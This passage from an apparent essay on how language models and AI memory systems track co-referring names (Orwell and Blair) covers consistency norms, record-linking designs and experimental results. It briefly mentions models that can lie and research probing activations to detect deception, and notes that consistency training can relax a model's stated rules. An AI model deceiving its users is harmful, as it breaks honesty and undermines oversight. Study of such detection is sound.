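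They also ran the third test. Adding the common name to the SMILES string, without saying what the drug treats, restored 91.8 to 99.4 per cent of the lost accuracy. Then, without changing the question, they ran a model on the common name, copied its activations from one layer, and put them in place of those that the SMILES string had produced. At the best layer, this restored at least 76 per cent of the difference in how probable the model made the right answer, and more than 100 per cent in most models. Activations from a different drug made the results worse. These experiments show that the models had the fact, but not by themselves that the models had the information that the two names refer to the same drug, because the researchers supplied that link in both cases.

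It is easy to underestimate how much models' answers vary for reasons unrelated to names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a test in which 36 models had to say what they knew about 136 people, projects and other things. Rewording the request while keeping the name changed the verdict on whether a model recognised something in 9 to 10 per cent of cases. Nishida and colleagues used a different task and different models, so we can't just subtract this from Pythia-12B's 23.7 per cent. But some of Pythia-12B's changed answers probably had little to do with who the question was about. Sedova and colleagues found an even clearer case, in which GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901 and then gave that date as his date of birth.

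Two results suggest that general instability isn't the full explanation either. Nishida and colleagues found the same differences between kinds of name when they reworded their questions, and random errors wouldn't be more common for initials than for accents. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that when the surrounding text led a model to a fact, replacing English personal names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones usually changed accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. An unfamiliar name alone doesn't seem to affect answers much, although changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

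Most of these experiments used small or old models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 much stronger ones in November 2026 on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

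Chance could produce most of that drop, so it is weak evidence that small changes confuse the models. A model that answers 97 per cent of questions correctly, with its errors falling at random, will get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89 per cent of the time. Random errors would likewise make a strong model occasionally give conflicting answers about Orwell and Blair, even if it has learned that they are the same man and always uses this fact. To find out how many of a model's conflicts are Frege cases, researchers would have to run all three tests in the table on the same model, with questions about the same people.

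## How should a system that must not contradict itself keep track of what its beliefs are about?

A language model that gives conflicting answers about Orwell and Blair is at fault only if it ought to be consistent. Most philosophers think people ought to be consistent, but that requirement doesn't apply to a toaster. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call something arational if norms of rationality don't apply to it, and irrational if they apply and it breaks them. They argue that some language models are arational and others aren't, depending on how developers trained them.

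### When coherence norms apply

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model that has only been pre-trained has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. They start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers train a model only to predict text. The resulting internal states are good or bad only according to how well they help with prediction. An accurate picture of the world would just be a means to that end, and a simpler, false picture would be better if it predicted the text equally well.

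Such a model has no reason to be consistent either. It learns from text full of contradictions, which a faithful model of that text should reproduce, whereas people learn from a world that contains none. If developers then train the model to be truthful, for example by having people rate its answers and rewarding the true ones, its states can acquire the function of being true. A norm against contradiction then applies, because contradictory states can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can reward only what they *believe* is true. They also point out that the model is still supposed to fit its original training text, so a contradiction may show that it learned the text well rather than that it is irrational.

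This argument seems to favour coarse contents. Consistency matters because truth matters, and "Orwell was born in India" and "Blair was not born in India" can't both be true, even if the model hasn't learned that Orwell is Blair. But applying the argument to degrees of belief shows a limit to this support.

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in *p* by asking it "Is it the case that *p*?" They add up the probabilities the model gives to all the ways of saying yes, then divide by the total for yes and no. If the probabilities are 0.45 for yes, 0.05 for no and 0.5 for other replies, the credence is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The question has to use a name, so a model can have one credence when the name is "Orwell" and another when it is "Blair", even though both names refer to the same person.

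To measure how inaccurate a set of credences is, they square each credence's distance from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and add up the results. James Joyce proved in 1998 that if credences break the rules of probability, some coherent set is less inaccurate whatever the world is like. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that Orwell was born in India and 0.8 that Blair was not. Compare this with credences of 0.55 and 0.45:

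| Possibility | Inaccuracy of 0.9 and 0.8 | Inaccuracy of 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| One man, born in India | 0.65 | 0.405 |
| One man, not born in India | 0.85 | 0.605 |
| Two men, and only Orwell was born in India | 0.05 | 0.505 |

If Orwell and Blair are one man, the second pair of credences is better wherever he was born. But if the model hasn't learned that they are, the last row still matters, and there its original credences are much better. So the accuracy argument counts against the model's credences only if we treat the identity as settled.

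### Consistent beliefs and consistent answers

The norm that Hofweber and colleagues defend applies to a system's internal states, whereas users usually want its answers not to conflict. A program could store its first answer to each question and always repeat it, without having any beliefs. Conversely, a model that writes a quarrel between two characters produces contradictory sentences without having contradictory beliefs. The definition of credence above covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, and Hofweber and colleagues say this definition won't work for a model that can lie. Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in a model's activations partly to detect deception.

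Users have good reason to want consistent answers. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 350 logic questions, each worded in several ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is no longer its newest model, was consistent on 86.6 per cent of the questions but on only 50 per cent of those with nested negations. Prompting it to reason step by step made no difference. The study warns against relying on such a model in law or medicine, even if most of its individual answers are right.

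Salmon's norm forbids conflicts only between corresponding ways of taking a proposition, so a system that doesn't know that Orwell is Blair could contradict itself about him without violating the norm. Someone who relied on the wrong answer would still be misled. A system that people depend on therefore needs a way to discover that two names stand for one thing, and to use that discovery, as well as to avoid the conflicts it can already recognise.

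### Three ways to file a fact

Suppose a system stores facts in explicit records and checks them for conflicts. We could design it in three ways:

- **Name records:** There is one record for each name.
- **Thing records:** There is one record for each person or thing, with a number such as 17 and a list of names.
- **Linked records:** There is a record for each name in each source, and a link between two records indicates that they concern the same thing. Each link comes with the evidence for it, and the system can withdraw it.

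The system might receive two sentences from different sources, "Orwell was born in India" and "Blair was not born in India". It might also receive two sentences about two people who share a name. The actor Steve McQueen was born in Indiana, and the film director Steve McQueen was born in London.

| Situation | Name records | Thing records | Linked records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system hasn't learned that Orwell is Blair | Misses the contradiction | Misses it | Misses it |
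| The system learns that Orwell is Blair | Still misses it | Finds it by merging two records | Finds it by adding a link |
| The system reads about both McQueens | Invents a contradiction | Invents one if it puts both men in one record | Invents one only if it links the records |
| The system discovers that it has treated two things as one | Has no way to separate them | Has to work out which facts belong to which thing | Removes the link |

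Name records fail both tests. Storing the sentence "Orwell is Blair" in Orwell's record would have no effect unless the system also had a rule for using it, and that rule would amount to a link.

Thing records work perfectly if the system always knows what each name stands for, because it puts both sentences about Orwell in record 17 and finds the contradiction at once. But if it later reads that Orwell is Blair, it can store this only as "17 is 17". If it opened two records by mistake, it can merge them, but the merged record won't show that the system had to learn that Orwell was Blair.

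With linked records, the discovery might go like this:

1. The Orwell record contains "born in India" and the Blair record contains "not born in India". There is no link, so the system reports no conflict.
2. The system reads in a biography that Orwell was Eric Blair's pen-name. It adds a link and cites the biography.
3. It checks the linked records together and finds the contradiction.
4. It compares the two original sources and marks the claim about Blair as doubtful.
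5. If the biography turns out to be unreliable, it removes the link and reconsiders the claim about Blair.

The system needs a separate record for each name *in each source*, because otherwise both McQueens would start in one record and no link could separate them. This creates many records, and comparing every pair among 1,000 records takes 499,500 comparisons. Errors from bad links also spread. If the system links Orwell to Eric Blair, and then wrongly links Eric Blair to a record labeled only "Blair" that is about Tony Blair, it will conclude that the author of *Animal Farm* was prime minister from 1997 to 2007.

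### Telephone numbers and the Morning Star

Early AI researchers wrote a program's knowledge as explicit formulas, so they had to decide what the symbols stood for. *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions* (McCarthy, 1979) gives an example in which Mike and Mary have the same telephone number. If Pat dials Mike's number, Pat dials Mary's. But if Pat *knows* Mike's number, it doesn't follow that Pat knows Mary's. A program that always replaces equals with equals will draw both conclusions.

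McCarthy's solution was to treat concepts as objects in their own right, alongside the things they are concepts of. He wrote concepts with a capital letter, so that *mike* is the man and *Mike* is the concept of him. *Telephone Mike* is the concept of Mike's number, and the function *denot* takes a concept to the thing it stands for. The shared number then gives us:

*denot*(*Telephone Mike*) = *denot*(*Telephone Mary*)

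This doesn't imply that *Telephone Mike* and *Telephone Mary* are the same concept. Dialling is a relation between Pat and a number, so the program can swap one description of the number for the other, but it can't do this for knowing, which is a relation between Pat and a concept. To conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, the program needs an extra premise, such as that Pat knows the two numbers are equal. McCarthy got this result without changing the rules of ordinary logic.

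Maida and Shapiro (1982), in *Intensional Concepts in Propositional Semantic Networks*, applied a similar idea to semantic networks, which store knowledge as nodes joined by labelled arrows. They wanted a network to model a thinker's beliefs rather than the world itself, so they argued that its nodes should stand only for things as the thinker conceives of them. Such a network has separate nodes for the Morning Star and the Evening Star, though both are Venus, and a separate proposition records that the two nodes pick out the same thing. Inference rules can then carry some facts from one node to the other. For example, if Mike and Mary have the same phone number and Ed dials Mike's, it follows that he dials Mary's. But if Pat knows Mike's number, it doesn't follow that Pat knows Mary's, unless Pat also knows that the numbers are the same.

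Other researchers thought it wasteful to keep two nodes for one thing and wanted to merge them. Maida and Shapiro objected that a merged network couldn't distinguish "John did not know that the Morning Star is the Evening Star" from "John did not know that the Morning Star is the Morning Star". But they accepted that people often merge their own representations. In experiments by the psychologist John Anderson, people memorised facts about "the smart Russian" and "the tall lawyer" and learned that these were the same man. They tended to copy facts from the less familiar description to the more familiar one, and gradually stopped using the less familiar one.

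Maida and Shapiro therefore proposed a compromise in which a network can merge nodes unless it has to represent what someone knows or believes about the things they stand for. If the network later receives a sentence that requires the distinction, such as "Pete doesn't know that Mike and Mary share a number", it has to split the node again. Maida and Shapiro predicted that people who had stored both descriptions together would find such a sentence harder to understand.

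Separate nodes didn't prevent every mistake. When Maida and Shapiro's network stored that Pat knew Mike's number and that Ed had dialled it, it also implied that Pat knew Ed had dialled it, because nearly everything connected to the node counted as part of what Pat knew. Maida and Shapiro admitted they had no general solution, only special rules for particular subjects or a richer kind of network.

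### What carries over to systems that learn

A language model has no nodes that an engineer can merge or split. Sakata and colleagues found that its activations group mentions of the same thing, but this grouping is a matter of degree and depends on the passage. It is clearest about a fifth of the way through the layers and then weakens, perhaps because the later layers are used to predict the next word. Engineers can retrain a model or edit a fact in it, but they have no list of links to check when two things treated as the same turn out to be different.

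The work of McCarthy and of Maida and Shapiro still shows how such a system should behave. A model that learns that Orwell is Blair should apply what it knows about his birthplace under either name. It shouldn't conclude that everyone who knew where Blair was born also knew where Orwell was born. We can test both behaviours by asking the model questions, without finding anything inside it that corresponds to a node. Developers can train the model to behave this way or give it a separate memory with explicit records.

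### Training for consistency

Developers normally train a model on one answer at a time. *Position* (2026) argues that this leaves out consistency, which is a relation between several answers. It proposes adding a weighted consistency score to the training objective. For example, a model could be penalized for saying that Orwell was born in India and that Blair wasn't. But the trainer would have to know that the questions about Orwell and Blair should get the same answer, and so would be sorting questions by what they are about for the model. The trainer would also have to leave out pairs whose answers can differ, such as "Did his childhood friend know that Blair was born in India?" and "Did his childhood friend know that Orwell was born in India?"

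A model can also become consistent by changing the part that was right. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to make a model's stated rules match its behavior. If a model complies with a request that its stated rule is to refuse, training can remove the mismatch by making it refuse or by relaxing the rule. Similarly, a model could become consistent about Orwell by wrongly giving Kent as his birthplace under both names. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), which found that models may give different dates for one event, offers ways to make answers more consistent but no effective way to make them both consistent and true. This is a serious limitation if, as Hofweber and colleagues argue, consistency matters only because truth does.

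*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that further training on a narrow subject can make models contradict themselves more when asked the same question repeatedly. Adding reasoning to the training answers didn't fully solve the problem. For models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, changing the tone of the training answers had no effect, but mixing in unrelated, innocuous data restored the original level of consistency. Since the question stays the same, these contradictions aren't Frege cases, and no system of links would prevent them.

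### Records outside the model

AI agents, which carry out long tasks, often store facts in a separate memory and look them up later. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested how well such memories replace old facts with new ones, such as the team that a cyclist now rides for. To do this, a memory has to recognise that a new statement is about the same person as an old one. Murshed used 468 facts that had changed over time, and compared statements that always used the full name with ones that switched to a short form, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. The table shows how often the statement that the memory ranked first was up to date:

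| How the memory matches a new statement to an old one | Full names (%) | Short names after the first mention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Similarity of the whole statements | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| Similarity of the names | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| Similarity of the names, also used to interpret the question | 98.9 | 83.1 |
| An ideal matcher that is told the right answer | 97.9 | 82.7 |

The name-record design matches exact names, and it fails badly as soon as the names vary. Even the ideal matcher does worse with short names, because the memory still has to find the right statement when someone asks a question. Simple rules produced all the short forms from the full names, so matching them was easier than matching "Orwell" to "Blair", which have nothing in common.

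Murshed also tested what happens when a memory finds the right statement but leaves outdated ones beside it. Two versions of the memory ranked the same statement first for every question, but only one had removed the outdated statements. A fairly small model, Qwen2.5 14B, answered 98.3 per cent of the questions correctly with that version and 32.7 per cent with the other. When Murshed added dates to the statements, the model scored 98.3 per cent with both. So a memory can keep conflicting facts if it labels them well. This favours linked records, because deletion is dangerous after a false merge. Murshed warns that a system can't recover one person's facts once it has overwritten them with another's.

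Many memory systems still merge records by spelling. *H-Mem* (2026) merges two records if the names match exactly and the things are of compatible types. This rule would merge the two McQueens, although the system keeps links to the original text that could expose the mistake. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) treats two names as aliases if one contains all the words of the other, which works for "halcyon" and "the halcyon" but would make "Blair" an alias of both "Eric Blair" and "Tony Blair". *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) also considers which other people a text mentions and when, which might connect Orwell with Blair if both names often appear beside his wife's. *ContextFact* (2026) has a language model reread the original dialogue and merges records only if the model confirms that they are about the same thing.

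False merges also happen with video. *ICM-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that watches videos and identifies people by face and voice. The agent assigned all three remarks in a conversation between two people to one character, so its memory recorded one person as praising their own work and answering their own question.

Two recent systems are closer to linked records. *DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for sales agents that links similar names but never merges them. If the system can't tell whether a question is about Zephyron Cloud Solutions or Zephyron Cloud Systems (both fictitious), it asks which one is meant. It responded correctly to 80 per cent of such questions, and none of eight other systems exceeded 40 per cent, but there were only 15 questions. On 71 questions that tested whether a system would confuse facts about similarly named companies, it scored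 81.7 per cent and the best of the other systems scored 90.1 per cent. Its links indicate that two names are easy to confuse, not that they name the same thing, so they protect against false merges but wouldn't help it discover that Orwell is Blair.

Missed identities are a bigger problem in computer security, where companies give the same group of hackers different names. Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *CortexCTI*, built a database that merges names when, for example, they share an official identifier or a report explicitly calls them aliases. It keeps weaker "possibly-same" links separate, so that a guess doesn't spread to other records. They tested it on 50 sets of reports, each about one adversary. On average, the best-matching record covered 90.0 per cent of the reports in a set, and 92.7 per cent of the reports it covered belonged to that set. The database reproduced 27 of the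 50 sets exactly, compared with 21 for an earlier database. These results suggest that a system can find many identities without merging names too freely, at least when its sources often state them explicitly.

After a system has matched its records, it still has to detect contradictions between them. In *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted false facts that conflicted with a memory's existing contents. Their system detected 66 per cent of the conflicts, while the best alternative detected 14 per cent.

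### Leaving the identities to an auditor

If a system can't always know what its names stand for, perhaps only an outside auditor should identify its beliefs by what they are about. The system would keep its records under names, and an auditor who knew what the names stood for would work out which thing each answer described and what property it gave that thing, then look for conflicts. Researchers already do something like this. Murshed scored each memory using facts from the database Wikidata, and Cheng and colleagues didn't give their system the correct grouping of reports until they evaluated it.

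McCarthy showed how to express an outsider's description of someone's knowledge. Kepler knew that nine is composite, meaning that it isn't prime. Astronomers counted nine planets when McCarthy was writing, so we can say that Kepler knew of the number of planets that it is composite, although he didn't know how many planets there were. In McCarthy's notation, we start with our own concept of the number of planets, use *denot* to find the number, and take a standard concept of that number, which Kepler also had. An auditor does the same when reporting that a system has contradicted itself about Orwell, even though the system used the name "Blair".

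In the examples above, the auditor would find the contradiction about Orwell and Blair before the system learned that they were one man, and wouldn't invent one about the McQueens. Finding a contradiction is valuable because it shows that at least one of the system's answers is false.

An auditor who recorded only things and properties couldn't tell what had gone wrong. Suppose one system says that Orwell was born in India and that Blair wasn't, and another says that Orwell was born in India and, a minute later, that Orwell wasn't. The auditor would report that both had asserted and denied ⟨Orwell, being born in India⟩. The first system may just need to learn that Orwell was Blair's pen-name, while the second has a fault that this information won't fix. To tell them apart, the auditor has to record the names as well.

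Auditors don't always know which names refer to the same thing either. Some security companies use "Lazarus" for a whole family of hacker groups, while others track part of it separately as APT38. An auditor who assumed that the two names were equivalent would find contradictions between reports that are all true. Semnani and colleagues' systems made a similar mistake when they confused namesakes in Wikipedia and reported false contradictions.

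The proposal also wrongly distinguishes between the system and an outside auditor, when what matters is whether either one knows that two names refer to the same thing. Once a system has good evidence that Orwell is Blair, it can check its own records by the thing they are about, just as an auditor would. An auditor who isn't sure of an identity needs revisable links as much as the system does.

### Storage or content?

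Linked records keep "Orwell" and "Blair" apart although both stand for the same man, which seems to support fine-grained accounts. Maida and Shapiro said explicitly that their nodes represented Frege's senses. But a coarse-grained theorist can reply that the distinction is in how the system stores its beliefs, not in what it believes. On this view, one record contains ⟨Orwell, being born in India⟩ and a separate record contains the negation of that same content. This is close to Heck's view that Fred has two beliefs with the same content.

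On this view, linking the records lets the system combine facts it previously kept apart, as Fred can once he learns that Twain is Clemens. The link does not give the system a new belief about Orwell.

A system can be unsure whether to link two of its records. It may be 30 per cent confident that Orwell is Blair, but if its beliefs have coarse contents, that would mean it is only 30 per cent confident that a man is himself. The theorist can say instead that the system is unsure whether the two records concern the same thing. This is an ordinary coarse content, about two records rather than a man. Boghossian objected to a similar account of people because many thinkers have no beliefs about their own concepts. The objection has less force here because engineers can design a system to represent its own records.

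The system may also need to represent other people's ignorance, for instance that Blair's friend doesn't realise who Orwell is. It then has to store how the friend thinks of him, so the system's belief is partly about a way of taking. The belief's content can still be coarse, because the system can describe the friend in terms of Salmon's BEL. Its belief is then about the friend, the proposition and the friend's way of taking it, and its content doesn't depend on how the system itself thinks of any of them.

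Fregeans can describe the same records as having different contents that pick out the same man. They can argue that this description is more natural when systems share information, because a system that passes on the claim about Blair should include the name and the source so that the recipient can correct it later. The coarse-grained theorist will answer that the name and source are only labels attached to the content. The engineer has to send them on either theory, so the success of linked records doesn't show which theory of content is right.
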